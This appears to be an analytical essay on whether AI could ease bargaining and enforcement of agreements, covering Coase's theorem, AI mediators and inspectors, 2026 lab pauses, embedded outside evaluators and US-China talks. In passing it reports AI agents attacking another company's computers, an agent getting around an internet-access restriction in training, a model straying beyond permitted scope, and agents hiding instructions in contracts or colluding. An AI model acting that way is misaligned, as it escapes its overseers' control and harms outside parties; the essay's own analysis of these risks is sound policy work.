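AI might shorten the talks as well. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily can settle externalities themselves, provided it is clear who has which rights. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to its neighbours and a filter costs $60. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because that is cheaper than compensating them. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it between $60 and $100 to install one. The factory installs a filter in both cases, and the allocation of rights affects only who pays for it.

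The deal is worth 40 in total, so it fails if reaching it costs more than that. If there are 100 neighbours and each spends 0.50 on meetings and lawyers, the talks cost 50 and the deal fails. If an AI agent can negotiate for each neighbour for 0.01, the talks cost 1.

A neighbour might still enjoy the clean air that others paid for without contributing. AI agents could make offers that take effect only if enough other people sign, which is tedious for 100 people to arrange themselves. This reduces the problem, though one neighbour can still block an offer that requires everyone to sign.

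Jurcys and Fenwick apply the argument to copyright. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and copyright owners, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. Owners of this size can afford lawyers, but if a freelance writer's article is worth $5 to an AI company and a contract costs $500 to draw up, neither side will start negotiating. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents acting for creators and users negotiate access, credit and payment. They also expect such agents to miscoordinate, fight and collude, so they want supervision that combines legal rules, technical protocols and institutions that watch the market as a whole.

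Forethought, a research group, makes the broader claim that near-future AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold each other to account.

Rival developers could use a confidential mediator to agree on a joint pause. Suppose one developer wants the pause to last at least four months and the other would accept up to six. Each keeps its limit secret, because the other would otherwise push it to that limit. If both tell their limits to a mediating program, it can propose a length between four and six months without revealing either limit. But both still have a reason to bluff. If the first developer claims to need at least five months and the second claims it could accept only four and a half, the program will report that no deal is possible, even though both would have accepted five.

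### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

The most serious objection is that the hard part is often enforcing an agreement. The two trading firms in the earlier example can see without a mediator that they would both do better if both checked their orders. But after agreeing to do so, each could still earn more by breaking the agreement while the other complied. Easier bargaining would help the factory's neighbours a great deal, because a filter is easy to see. It would help the trading firms only if somebody also detected and penalised cheating.

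By Coase's argument, the factory will install a filter, but the price may be unfair. If the factory has the right to pollute and a much better negotiating agent, it may get 95 from the neighbours even though it would have settled for 65. Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" among the ethical problems of a world with many AI agents.

Making deals easier can also encourage threats. A factory owner with no wish to pollute could announce plans for a smoky furnace so that his neighbours would pay him not to build it. Similarly, an AI developer could exaggerate its plans to win concessions for dropping them.

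An agent might also manipulate the other party's agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a draft contract. A person who signs one bad contract may notice and learn from it, but if their agent signs a thousand a day, the losses can be large before anyone reads the contracts.

Finally, people may not trust an agent that somebody else built. A Chinese official is unlikely to accept an American company's model as mediator in talks about American AI companies. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argued that whoever controlled the system groups use to reach agreements would accumulate power, and that the same tools would make collusion more efficient. I expect this distrust to matter least in small commercial deals, where people can choose among many agents, and most in a treaty.

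AI may be more useful for checking an agreement than for reaching one. An AI inspector could read a developer's training records every day and report only whether the developer had kept to the limit. The developer could then delete that copy of the inspector so that it couldn't pass on secrets, as in Shulman's proposal for inspectors that forget.

If research runs at ten times the old pace and each step takes as long as the table shows, a party that cheats gains 7.5 years of progress, measured at the old pace, before it is penalized. An inspector that discovers violations within a day would cut this to about 2.5 years, nearly all of it due to the three months people take to decide on and apply the penalty.

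Inspection works only if the inspector sees all the records and is loyal to neither side. METR ran into the problem of loyalty when it relied on an OpenAI model to analyse what OpenAI's own agents had done.

### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

Events in 2026 give some idea of how much companies will slow down without an agreement. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence of pressure to race, because a company known for caution made that caution depend on its position relative to rivals. It also fits the race models, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is.

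In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees of competing companies may well prefer that everyone slow down, and they can say so without giving up ground to a rival. But a company that slowed down alone could lose ground. The letter also doesn't show what most employees think, because the people who signed it chose to do so.

Some companies then stopped some work for a while. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic also had incidents and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company announced a wider pause for its most capable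 models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in tests, Reuters reported.

Each company had reasons to stop that would have applied even without competitors. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. In the example of the trading firms, skipping the check earns a firm an extra 50 before the cost of errors, so skipping becomes unprofitable once errors cost the firm itself more than 50. The pauses suggest that the developers' own expected losses had likewise come to exceed what they would gain by continuing. We can't tell from these pauses whether a developer would give up progress to protect outsiders when its own business was not in danger.

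They do count against the strongest version of the claim, that companies in a race can never stop, because OpenAI lost working time while its rivals were free to continue. But the loss in August was modest, because two weeks at twice the old pace is only four weeks of progress at the old pace.

In a coordinated pause, each company would stop because the others had promised to stop, and would keep its own promise even if it thought its models were safe. Someone would also have to check that they had all stopped. None of the pauses in August and September worked like this. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, but each was dealing with its own incidents.

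### A pledge and a matching pledge

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed something closer to coordination on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety has time to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with access like an employee's.
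- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That timeline would leave little time for legislation, and his earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described political institutions as very slow. He therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while governments work on laws.

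Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

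Altman's reply shows that one developer's commitment can lead a rival to make a similar one without any threat of punishment. But the companies chose the step that required the least sacrifice, since an evaluator slows a company down only if the company or a government acts on the evaluator's findings.

Working out the details took longer than making the pledges. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

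On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The next table compares three of the arrangements, using details from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

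| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
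| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people for four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a weaker standard than Altman's promise. OpenAI may now intend to meet only that weaker standard, though it calls this a first phase.

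OpenAI's signed agreements came 65 days after Altman's pledge. It took that long to agree on one provision that the companies and evaluators all said they wanted. The length of the tasks AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every four months, so it would have grown by roughly 45% in those 65 days if the trend held.

### Whether the evaluators could check a limit

A limit on the pace of progress would make evaluators' work harder. Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its computing power and training because the information is commercially sensitive. An evaluator would need this information to tell how fast a developer was moving. It could review the figures in confidence and publish only whether the developer had kept to the limit, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

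Rivals would find this easier if the same evaluator visited all of them. One precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But one measure that companies discussed in October would stop evaluators from working inside more than one laboratory at a time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare companies.

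Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies that invite them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own evaluators or have other significant business with them. One of Anthropic's evaluators is part of the consulting firm Accenture, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If so, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter. The magazine also notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

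Employees may be the quickest source of information about a violation, if they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed their account. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, evaluators who hear nothing from staff will discover problems later.

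### The charge of forming a cartel

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition regulators are rightly suspicious of rivals who agree to limit what they produce. The pricing programs that kept prices high were also a case of cooperation between competitors, and customers paid more as a result.

Several critics think this is the real purpose of the proposal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to The American Conservative, costly rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

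A limit that slows every developer equally benefits the leader more than its followers. Suppose a follower is three months behind. If both developers work at half speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. The follower therefore has reason to demand something in return for agreeing to the limit, such as access to the leader's safety research.

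But companies will voluntarily accept only agreements that benefit them in some way, so the better test is what an agreement covers and who checks it. A competition authority could permit an externally verified limit on untested capabilities but forbid a private understanding about prices or release dates. A law would also avoid most of the problem. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken towards them.

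### Washington and Beijing

American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such restrictions slow a rival without requiring its consent or inspections on its territory, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

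On September 25 and 26 the US and Chinese governments announced that they had agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

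Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, eight weeks after announcing it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on technology exports, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures.

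An incident channel is useful even between states that are racing. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and attacks a Chinese power company, a quick message could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate American attack. Neither side has to slow down or trust the other much to use the channel, which is probably why they could agree on it.

Bessent also announced on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This responds directly to the fear that each side will remove people from its decisions in order to react faster, but it would be extremely hard to verify. A state could keep an officer in the process during peacetime, then remove the officer in a crisis by changing a software setting.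 Inspectors who had visited the week before would have found nothing wrong, and the other side might learn of the change only from the speed of the attack.
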